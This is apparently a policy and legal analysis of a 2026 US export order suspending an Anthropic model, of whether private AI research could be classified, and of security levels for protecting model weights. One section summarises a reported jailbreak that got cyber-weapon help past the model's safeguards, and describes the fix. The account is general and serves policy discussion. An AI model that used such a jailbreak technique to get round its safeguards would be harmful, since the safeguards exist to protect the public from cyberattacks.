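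Using a model may not even count as an export, since customers never receive the weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power.

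The government could reply that access amounts to a release because a rival can distill the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to sharing compiled software. Giving a compiled program to a foreigner inside the country is not a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison helps Anthropic, but the company has itself complained about distillation, so it would struggle to argue that such copying is only theoretical.

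Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that a model's individual answers are controlled technology if they contain information needed for, say, cyberattack tools. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch those answers.

The order was easier to justify for employees who handled the weights, since a copy of the weights is much closer to a blueprint than a chatbot's reply is. But no court ruled on any of this. Legion sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the export control statute, and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

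### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown officials a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable. A senior official also accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

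Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. In its account, the technique essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. When the company later tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

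If those results are right, China's military could have used Kimi to get everything in Amazon's report, so the order kept none of it from the military. But Anthropic tested only what the report contained, not what a patient attacker could have obtained with the same technique. Outsiders would need the report to judge that.

The two sides may also have been applying different standards. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling any model with a dangerous capability. Anthropic's defense depends on the first standard. A serious argument for the second is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But the government did not apply that standard consistently, since it left GPT-5.5 on the market.

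That inconsistency led some to suspect that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon, and Pete Hegseth's public celebration of the order added to the suspicion. Two weeks later, however, the government pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so a grudge against Anthropic is a less complete explanation.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing models, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account of their view is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the order,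 although strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

### Rule by private letter

Many critics objected less to the government's power to stop a dangerous release than to how it used that power. Anthropic itself had said that officials should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent process set by statute. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asking what evidence he had, what would get the order lifted, and whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process for controls on emerging technology.

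Kessler said in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that is-informed letters did not need one. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Other labs could not tell from such a letter what standard their own models had to meet.

The best defense of the method is its speed, since a public rulemaking can take months. The jailbreak also had to stay secret until Anthropic had fixed it. But neither point explains why Lutnick withheld his reasons from Anthropic, which already had a report it believed to be the basis for the order.

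### The order beside classification

| Feature | June 12 order | State classification |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates the secret | The commerce secretary | The president, the vice president, or an official with written authority |
| Legal basis | Export control statute and regulations | Mainly Executive Order 13526 |
| How a person gains access | US citizenship or a green card; for others, the company needs a license | Clearance, nondisclosure agreement and need-to-know |
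| Compartments | None; from June 26, a list of approved organizations for Mythos 5 | Special access programs |
| Penalties | Civil penalties; up to 20 years in prison for willful violations | Loss of job or access; criminal prosecution |
| May the holder disclose at will? | The models, only to Americans and green card holders; facts about them, largely yes | No |
| Expiry and review | No end date; Commerce withdrew it after 18 days | A set date, usually within 25 years |
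| Outside oversight | No standing overseer; questions from Congress and lawsuits | Oversight office and appeals panel, both within the executive branch |

Like classification, the order came from the state and carried the threat of prison. For those 18 days, Anthropic's chief executive could not legally offer Fable worldwide without an official's permission. By that test, the restrictions on the model went well beyond ordinary trade secrecy.

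But the order determined who could use Fable in a way that would make little sense for a state secret. An American hacker with a criminal record could lawfully have used it, while a British intelligence analyst with the highest clearance could not. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but under the order Anthropic would have needed a license before the institute's non-American staff could test them again. Nobody had to show a need to know, and organizations on the June 26 list were approved as a whole, without a check on each employee.

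The order was also secret mainly in form. The government did not publish it, but Anthropic announced it within hours, named the models, described the alleged flaw and argued that the government was wrong. A contractor that did the same with a classified order could lose its clearance and face prosecution. However, a classified document normally has an expiry date, and Lutnick's order was to last "until further notice". No rule required it to end, but it ended quickly because both sides wanted a settlement.

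### Has the government done it again?

No similar order to another AI lab has become public. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the letters are private and another company might have complied quietly. A lab with hundreds of millions of users could hardly hide a shutdown on the scale of Fable's, but an order that stopped a model before release could stay secret.

The threat of another letter may be enough to make labs follow the officially voluntary path in Executive Order 14409. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next lab cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that path.

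The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not turned the June letter into a general rule. In November it published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center that will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Because the license applies to the chips, BIS did not have to decide whether using a model is an export.

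The same rule formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this also removed the export classification for AI model weights. US export regulations therefore no longer have a dedicated category for weights, the part of a model that fits export law best. That would not necessarily prevent another letter like Lutnick's, since the military intelligence provision he cited can apply to any item under the regulations, even one without its own category.

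## Could the government classify a private lab's research?

Lutnick's June letter restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models, but it did not make the research behind them a government secret. Officials would have to classify the research to do that, and the law gives them little power over what a private company discovers with its own money. The legal argument has four premises:

1. The classification order covers only information that is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government.
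2. A lab that pays for its own research, without a government contract or grant, normally produces information that meets none of these conditions.
3. The Atomic Energy Act covers private information as well, but only if it concerns nuclear weapons, nuclear material or nuclear energy.
4. No other statute gives officials a general power to classify unpublished private research.

If all four hold, a lab's privately funded research normally can't be classified unless it strays into nuclear physics.

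The wording in the first premise was still in force in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The order's definition of "information", as published by the same office, repeats the condition, so purely private research isn't "information" under the order.

The word most open to a broad reading is "control", which the order does not define. An official might argue that a lab's research comes under government control once the lab needs an export license to share it. But a license requirement only limits whom a company may give its technology to. The company still owns the technology and decides what to do with it in the United States.

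A president could delete the condition by signing a new order. That would change what officials may classify, but it would not by itself oblige a company with no government ties to comply. The current order's sanctions apply to government employees and to contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. To punish anyone else, the government needs a statute. The Supreme Court took a similar view of presidential power in 1952, when it ruled that Harry Truman could not seize private steel mills without authority from Congress.

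The fourth premise has a narrow exception for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, even if the inventor developed the idea privately. The inventor can claim compensation. A lab can mostly avoid this risk by not applying for a patent, and a company that prefers trade secrecy wouldn't apply anyway.

### Secret from birth

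The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category of secret information called "Restricted Data". It covers all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified. The definition does not mention who owns the data or who paid for it.

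Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment someone creates it. Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this would apply even to a Princeton undergraduate who worked it out independently. A person who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can face ten years in prison. If the person intends that result, the maximum is life.

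The Energy Department's own rules are more cautious, allowing only the secretary or deputy secretary to determine that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and only in writing (eCFR). The department must also announce each such decision, though the notice need not reveal any details (FindLaw, *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*).

Officials seem to have used this power rarely. The Federation of American Scientists once reported a single known case, then issued a correction after current and former heads of the department's classification office recalled others. One involved a laser method for separating isotopes, which can be used to enrich uranium. Another involved laser fusion technology that a private company, KMS Fusion, developed in the early 1970s. Both technologies are much more closely related to nuclear weapons than language models are.

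### The hydrogen bomb article

The government tested the born-secret theory in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for The Progressive, a political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He said he had pieced this together using only unclassified sources. On February 27 the magazine sent the Energy Department a copy and asked it to check the technical details. Department officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

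The First Amendment lawyer Goodale (1979) explained in the column *‘Born Classified’* how unusual the government's theory was. Officials had to show only that the information met the statutory definition and that the publisher had the required knowledge, not that anyone had classified or leaked it.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, and that it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War. His reasons were that the study was historical and that no statute specifically prohibited its publication.

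On March 26, Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical parts of the article. He based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, he would infringe press freedom, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing it might result in nuclear war.

The secret came out despite the injunction. *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, describes how physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed it. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper then published a letter from Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that also disclosed the secret. The government dropped its case, the appeals court vacated the injunction, and The Progressive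 published the article that November.

The case left the constitutional question open because no higher court ruled on it. Warren had decided only that the government was likely to win, and his opinion binds no other court. The facts were also unusually favorable to the government, which could point to a weapon whose effects everyone understood. Even so, the injunction kept the information secret for only about six months.

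### Cryptography and the 1985 directive

Cryptography is a closer parallel to AI because civilians made major discoveries in a field that the NSA had dominated. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography research might violate arms export rules. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but lifted the order after protests.

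The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with the researchers. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The NSA did not gain the power to classify academic work, and open research on codes continued to grow.

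By 1985, officials had spent several years considering controls on "sensitive, but unclassified" research, the subject of a 1982 White House review ordered in *NSSD 14-82*. That year, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which said that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded fundamental research, agencies had to classify it. They could not restrict such research without classifying it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

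That exception matters because export law is one such statute. A November 1985 article in Physics Today warned that agencies could still use export and arms regulations against unclassified work. The Defense Department has since reaffirmed the directive for research it funds, according to the Association of American Universities' *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

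The directive gives today's labs little protection. It applies to federally funded research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and it expressly excludes proprietary research. A lab that keeps its training methods secret can hardly claim that the directive covers them.

### A model that works out a bomb design

The government could already classify what a private AI model produces on only one subject, nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US arsenal, began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that a pilot program with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive. In August 2025 the company said that it and the agency had built a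 classifier to separate worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones, and that it was 96% accurate in early tests.

Suppose a lab trains a model only on public physics papers, and the model correctly describes an unpublished part of a hydrogen bomb's design. Under the born-secret theory, that description is Restricted Data even though its sources were public. *The Progressive* supports this reading, since Warren accepted that someone could reach a secret by combining public facts.

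The lab might not know whether the model's answer was correct, because its uncleared staff could not check it against the real design, and an official who confirmed it to them would be revealing a secret. This is a good reason for the lab to let cleared government testers examine the model, but for the same reason the lab may never see the full results.

It is less clear whether the weights would be secret too. Zhang and Henderson suggest that they might be if the nuclear information is embedded in them and anyone can extract it, as with an open-weight model. If a closed model's filters reliably block such answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret. But the nuclear information is not stored in a separate part of the weights that officials could redact, so classifying the file could take a whole commercial product off the market.

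Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a developer would be liable if its model gave out Restricted Data. That seems too confident, because the government would still have to show that the developer had reason to believe the data would cause harm. Zhang and Henderson note that officials could cite labs' own warnings about nuclear risk as evidence of this. If courts accepted such evidence, labs would have a reason to publish fewer warnings.

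The government could act before any harm occurred, because the attorney general can ask a court to stop someone who is about to violate the act, as happened in 1979. However, an injunction against releasing the weights would not make the lab's training method secret, because a general training method is not data about weapons design, even if one of the models it produces is good at physics.

### A training method with no government involvement

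If a lab uses its investors' money and no government data, staff or computers to invent a cheaper way to train models, and does not apply for a patent, neither the order nor the Atomic Energy Act covers the method. Officials could not classify it, even if they feared that China would get it.

The answer is harder if the lab also works for the military. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Selling the department a finished model does not mean the lab produced its earlier research "for" the government. If the department pays the lab to adapt a method from that research for a secret project, the department could probably classify the adaptation, but the original method would remain the lab's.

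An engineer might improve the method for a classified project on Monday and for the commercial model on Tuesday, and would have to keep Monday's ideas out of the commercial model.

### What would change the answer

The government could extend classification to more AI research by paying for the work or taking control of it. This would require only a contract that the lab was willing to sign, not a new law. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a formal push for the Energy Department's national laboratories to work with frontier AI companies. Research that a company produces jointly with government scientists could meet the order's ownership condition, depending on the terms of the partnership.

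The administration's stated strategy also relies on such relationships. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that the government no longer controls the core technology, so it offers companies contracts and security partnerships. Labs can decline, though Anthropic suffered considerably for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

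Congress could go further with a statute modeled on the Atomic Energy Act. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) describe how such a statute might authorize certain agencies to classify sensitive AI research, including research done outside government. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He and Mark call research classification a sound policy but do not say it should take priority over others.

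They argue that agencies could not do this under existing law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political significance. Whether to classify the AI industry's main discoveries would almost certainly be such a question.

For the same reason, Mark and Scher doubt that officials could rely on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industrial supplies toward national defense. The government can use it to put its own orders first, prevent hoarding of scarce materials and demand information from companies. But the act is meant to secure supplies, and classifying research would restrict them. Hegseth's threat to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude was closer to that purpose.

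Zhang and Henderson want the government to make better use of the Atomic Energy Act. They propose published thresholds for when a model raises nuclear secrecy questions, and a clear process for smaller developers that lack the big labs' contacts in Washington. They also ask whether restricting information is the right tool. They suggest that if ordinary people can get models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, the government might do better to focus on later steps toward a weapon.

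A nuclear-style law would be harder to enforce for AI. Even someone who knows how to design a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium to build one, and governments can guard those materials. AI developers need chips, which governments can also control to some extent, but Mark and Scher expect the physical barriers to be lower. A second lab might also discover a classified method independently. Under a born-secret rule, its researchers could unknowingly break the law by discussing their own idea.

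### The free-speech objection

An order that blocks publication in advance is a "prior restraint", and American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case, two justices would have allowed one only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Mark and Scher think the government would struggle to meet this test for AI research because the dangers are still speculative.

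Since they wrote in 2025, officials have gained better evidence, at least about hacking. Mythos Preview showed that a model can be dangerous in the wrong hands. But a paper on cheaper training leads to an attack only if someone reads it, trains a model with it, and uses that model to break into something. Warren overlooked a similar gap between an article and a finished bomb only because the possible harm was nuclear war.

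The courts might protect a training method more strongly than the weights it produces. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal district court held that the program's source code was speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing, which never took place because the government loosened its rules, so this question also remained open. Mark and Scher argue that people write and discuss training algorithms much as Bernstein discussed Snuffle, whereas weights are instructions to a machine. If they are right, the government could restrict weights more easily than a conference paper, even if the paper would help a rival more than stolen weights would.

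They also expect a licensing system for models to survive a legal challenge more easily than research classification. Such a system would need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. The June export order had few of these safeguards.

But the First Amendment protects a lab only if it wants to speak. A company that already keeps a training method secret has little reason to sue when an official tells it to continue. It might object more to losing the right to use or sell the method. In that case it could ask for compensation, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. The company's researchers may want to publish when their employer does not, but their contracts usually forbid it.

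The objection is weaker still when someone has agreed to government review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review, even though his book contained no classified information. A researcher who signs a similar agreement to work on a government project gives up much of the protection that The Progressive had.

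## What would government-grade security require?

Officials generally can't classify a lab's privately funded research, but a lab can let them help protect it. Several proposals would give labs government vetting, intelligence or buildings to keep foreign spies from stealing their models. Most aim for the upper levels of RAND's five-level security scale.

### RAND's scale

The scale comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies. The report sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources. Each security level describes a system that should withstand one group and all weaker groups.

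| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them harder; an insider-threat program |
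| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; protection equivalent to the rules for Top Secret compartments |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defense rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND offered these lists as benchmarks for security teams, not as a standard that a lab could pass or fail.

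The most capable states can mount SL4-type operations more than a hundred times a year, but they give top priority to only a handful. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public knowledge.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Even a lab that met every SL5 benchmark could not be sure it was safe from such an operation.

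SL5 also conflicts with selling access to a model, because customers need to connect to the model and SL5 requires an isolated network. RAND made an exception for models in commercial use and called for more research on how to protect them. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard mainly for a lab whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, since such a model may be worth more to the company when used internally than when sold. SL5 therefore best suits models that a company uses only internally.

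*Security*, a 2025 talk about protecting data centers and weights, noted that the labs' security levels were not public. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives one commentator's estimate for 2026, about SL3. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement that its controls are not meant to stop the most capable states. The essay also notes that Anthropic's rule on approved software is an SL4 measure, but that its limits on outgoing data are enforced through the network, while SL4 requires them to be enforced through hardware.

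### Protecting ideas as well as files

The 2024 scale covers only weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends it to training methods and other technical know-how. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab whose methods were two years ahead of a rival's would need an eighth as much computation to reach the same performance.

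The scale relies mainly on compartments. At level two, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level three adds formal compartments with codewords and separate nondisclosure agreements, which OpenAI's reported tents seem to resemble. At level four, encryption separates the compartments, and employees must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review. At level five, people who work on the most protected methods need a government clearance or an equivalent check. They can't do this work from home or belong to more than one top compartment, and they may have to live on site.

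The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about the upper security levels. Those from intelligence agencies mostly considered soundproof and shielded rooms essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. People generally accepted both that strict security was needed and that it would disrupt research, whichever point they stressed, but they disagreed about whether protecting a particular secret justified the disruption. A lab can choose different levels for different assets, such as level four for its weights and level two for its methods.

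### A government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential case for government involvement in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He had worked at OpenAI, where he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security. The company later fired him, allegedly for leaking information. He wants the United States to guard weights and algorithmic secrets as closely as the designs of its bombers and submarines. All researchers would need clearances and would work in the kind of secure room where officials handle classified documents. They would also have to accept constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. The NSA or a similar agency would continually test the defenses.

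Aschenbrenner accepts that companies can resist ordinary industrial espionage. Quantitative trading firms, for example, keep secrets that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. But he argues that only the state can investigate employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on long experience with foreign spies. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably still steal model weights after a private crash program to secure them, and that only something close to a government project could bring the risk below 10%.

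Aschenbrenner's claim that the labs had basically no background checks or internal barriers is no longer true of OpenAI or Anthropic. He also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but there isn't enough public information to tell whether he was right.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) ask how a national project could build AI far more capable than people. Their company, Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab staff, intelligence professionals and data center builders. Harris and Harris want a new data center with security designed in from the start. Existing data centers depend on Chinese components that could be used for spying or sabotage, and moving production of those components to the United States would take years. They also consider researchers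 with family or financial ties to China an insider risk, even if those researchers are US citizens.

In this plan, the government would protect the project, which would also work to disrupt similar projects abroad. Harris and Harris therefore want a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. They ask whether the government should nationalize the labs or put them under contract. Nationalization would make it much easier to classify the research, because the government would own it.

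They say that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab, and that insiders told them foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Their sources are anonymous, and no such theft has been publicly confirmed. If they are right, better security would come too late for the stolen models but could still protect later ones.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes leaving the labs in private hands and having the government build secure data centers for them. The Defense or Energy Department would start with small prototypes and then build full-scale sites, which the government would own and run with private partners. Only vetted people needed to operate a site could enter it. The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would test strategically important AI systems every quarter. Key industry staff would also get clearances faster, so they could read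 classified warnings about threats to their companies.

### A private clearance system

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to reach the same level of security with the labs in charge. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, adapts the government's rules for secure rooms. It replaces their references to classified information with "SL5-protected information", which includes models that the lab itself designates. The lab's chief security officer or site manager approves the rooms, and a private clearance substitutes for the government's.

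The private clearance has five tiers. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a version of the government's clearance questionnaire, and the lab checks the answers against sources it can lawfully use. Candidates for the top two tiers are also interviewed. Staff in the third tier and above must report foreign contacts, and those in the fifth also accept restrictions after they leave the company. Only people in the fifth tier may enter the secure zones without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Every computer with access to the protected network must be in one of these zones, so many ordinary researchers might need either fifth-tier clearance or a constant escort.

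The employment laws that limit ordinary background checks would also limit this system, and California voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances. They leave open whether it is strong enough, and suggest that labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws to vet people properly.

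The system treats employees much as classification does, but it lacks classification's legal force. A lab could publish an "SL5-protected" method without asking any government official.

### Who would check the labs?

A lab that approves its own secure rooms has an incentive to be lenient. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and uses them to develop four ways to govern the labs' security.

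| Approach | Who leads | Which labs it covers | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a law from Congress | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing | Those that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
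| Industry certification | A consortium of companies and other groups | Those that join | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Each lab, with help from agencies | Those that want help | Low | Low |

Of the four approaches they rated, Mitch and colleagues think mandatory standards have the best chance of stopping foreign states, though the ratings reflect their judgment rather than measurement. Under these standards, government inspectors could visit a lab, test its defenses and suspend its operations. None of the four approaches depends on classifying the labs' research. Nuclear power companies similarly must follow federal security rules, even though most of their business information is not a state secret.

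The Trump administration has so far chosen voluntary collaboration. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, directed defense, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, or by early October. The partnerships are meant to protect the most advanced AI technologies from threats including distillation. Agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, take part in security research and exercises, and help protect data centers. The memorandum does not require lab employees to get clearances, although anyone who receives classified intelligence would need one.

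### What a company can't do for itself

Intelligence about threats is probably the most useful thing the government could offer labs. Suppose an agency intercepts a message showing that a foreign service plans to approach one of a lab's engineers. The lab could warn the engineer and monitor access to the files the spies want, but it could not have intercepted the message on its own. The government can also check job applicants against its intelligence files.

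A lab might get some of these benefits without clearances. Nevo proposes that federal agencies develop a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access, and cites nuclear power as a precedent. Private nuclear plant operators must run background checks, including of FBI criminal records, on anyone with unescorted access. These checks don't require citizenship, so a similar law for AI could let labs use government records and exempt the labs from some employment rules without excluding foreign researchers.

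### Cost and speed

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. He argues that the labs won't spend enough on their own because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. A lab that spent heavily on security could also fall behind rivals that did not. Both points favor public funding or a rule that binds every lab. *Closing the AI Security Gap* responds that the labs can afford to contribute, noting that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. A high valuation helps a company raise money, although it isn't cash the company can spend.

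The effect on research may be harder to accept. The SL5 draft keeps weights in enclaves, each within a single building, and physically limits how much data can leave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centers.

Aschenbrenner replies that the country would be better off doing research at 90% of its current speed with its secrets intact than at full speed with everything stolen. The comparison assumes that almost everything leaks without strict security and almost nothing leaks with it. Suppose the labs make 100 advances a year and spies steal 5 of them. If strict security slows research by 10%, the labs keep at most 90 advances to themselves instead of 95, so it isn't worth it. If spies steal 40, strict security is worth it even if a few advances still leak. Outsiders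 don't know how many advances are stolen, and the labs may not know either.

Nevo's more modest reply is that the government can develop the tools and buildings now without requiring anyone to use them. Preparing need not slow research, and it would save years if a model suddenly needed protection. The SL5 Task Force similarly wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. This answers the objection to preparing, but a lab would still have to work more slowly once it activated the system.

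### Small firms and foreign staff

A startup can't easily pay for an isolated data center or a team of former intelligence officers, so strict rules could protect the largest labs from competition. Mitch and colleagues answer that regulators should match the requirements to each company's risk and capacity. That would exempt most small firms, but not one that trained a dangerous model. Nevo's prototype sites could help such a firm, because they would also house models in an emergency if they turned out to need protection after training.

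The government generally gives clearances only to citizens, so Aschenbrenner's plan could shut out a large share of current researchers. A private clearance would avoid a formal ban, but a lab would find it hard to check the past of someone who grew up in China. Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of any given breakthrough, which suggests a partial solution. The lab could apply the strictest vetting to those people and let foreign colleagues work on other projects. It would then keep more of its staff, though the best foreign researchers may not want to stay at a lab that keeps them away from its most important work.

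### Dependence on the government

A lab that relied on the government for vetting, warnings and data centers would find it harder to refuse official demands. NSPM-11 offers help, but it also tells agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able, without the government's approval, to disable or significantly change an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year, for purposes that include sharing threat intelligence. A lab that fell out with the Pentagon might continue to receive warnings, but only as long as an agency head renewed the exception.

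A lab that invites the NSA to look for weaknesses also reveals them to an agency whose job includes breaking into computers. In its 2024 analysis, RAND mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state, and warned that weights are much harder to protect from a lab's own government.

Supporters of the partnerships can reply that the arrangements are voluntary and that the government needs the labs too. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the government can't replicate the technology or easily give it up. This dependence gives the labs some bargaining power, although the Pentagon's replacement of Claude suggests that a single lab has less than the industry as a whole.

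### Adopted and proposed

The labs have adopted some measures on RAND's lists, but none has publicly shown that it meets SL4 or SL5. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but this does not mean that they or their employers endorse it. According to MATS, an AI safety research program, Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier labs.

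NSPM-11 is a presidential directive that officials must carry out, but it doesn't require any company to take part. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted guidance on AI data centers and accepted comments on it until September 25. The law firm Wiley Rein writes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the guidance is voluntary for private companies but could later become a condition of federal contracts. The draft covers computing systems and leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to a related project.

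The national superintelligence project, the government-owned SL5 data centers and the mandatory inspections remain proposals. For now, each lab decides how much security its research needs and how much delay it will accept to get it.

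## Do transparency laws offset the secrecy?

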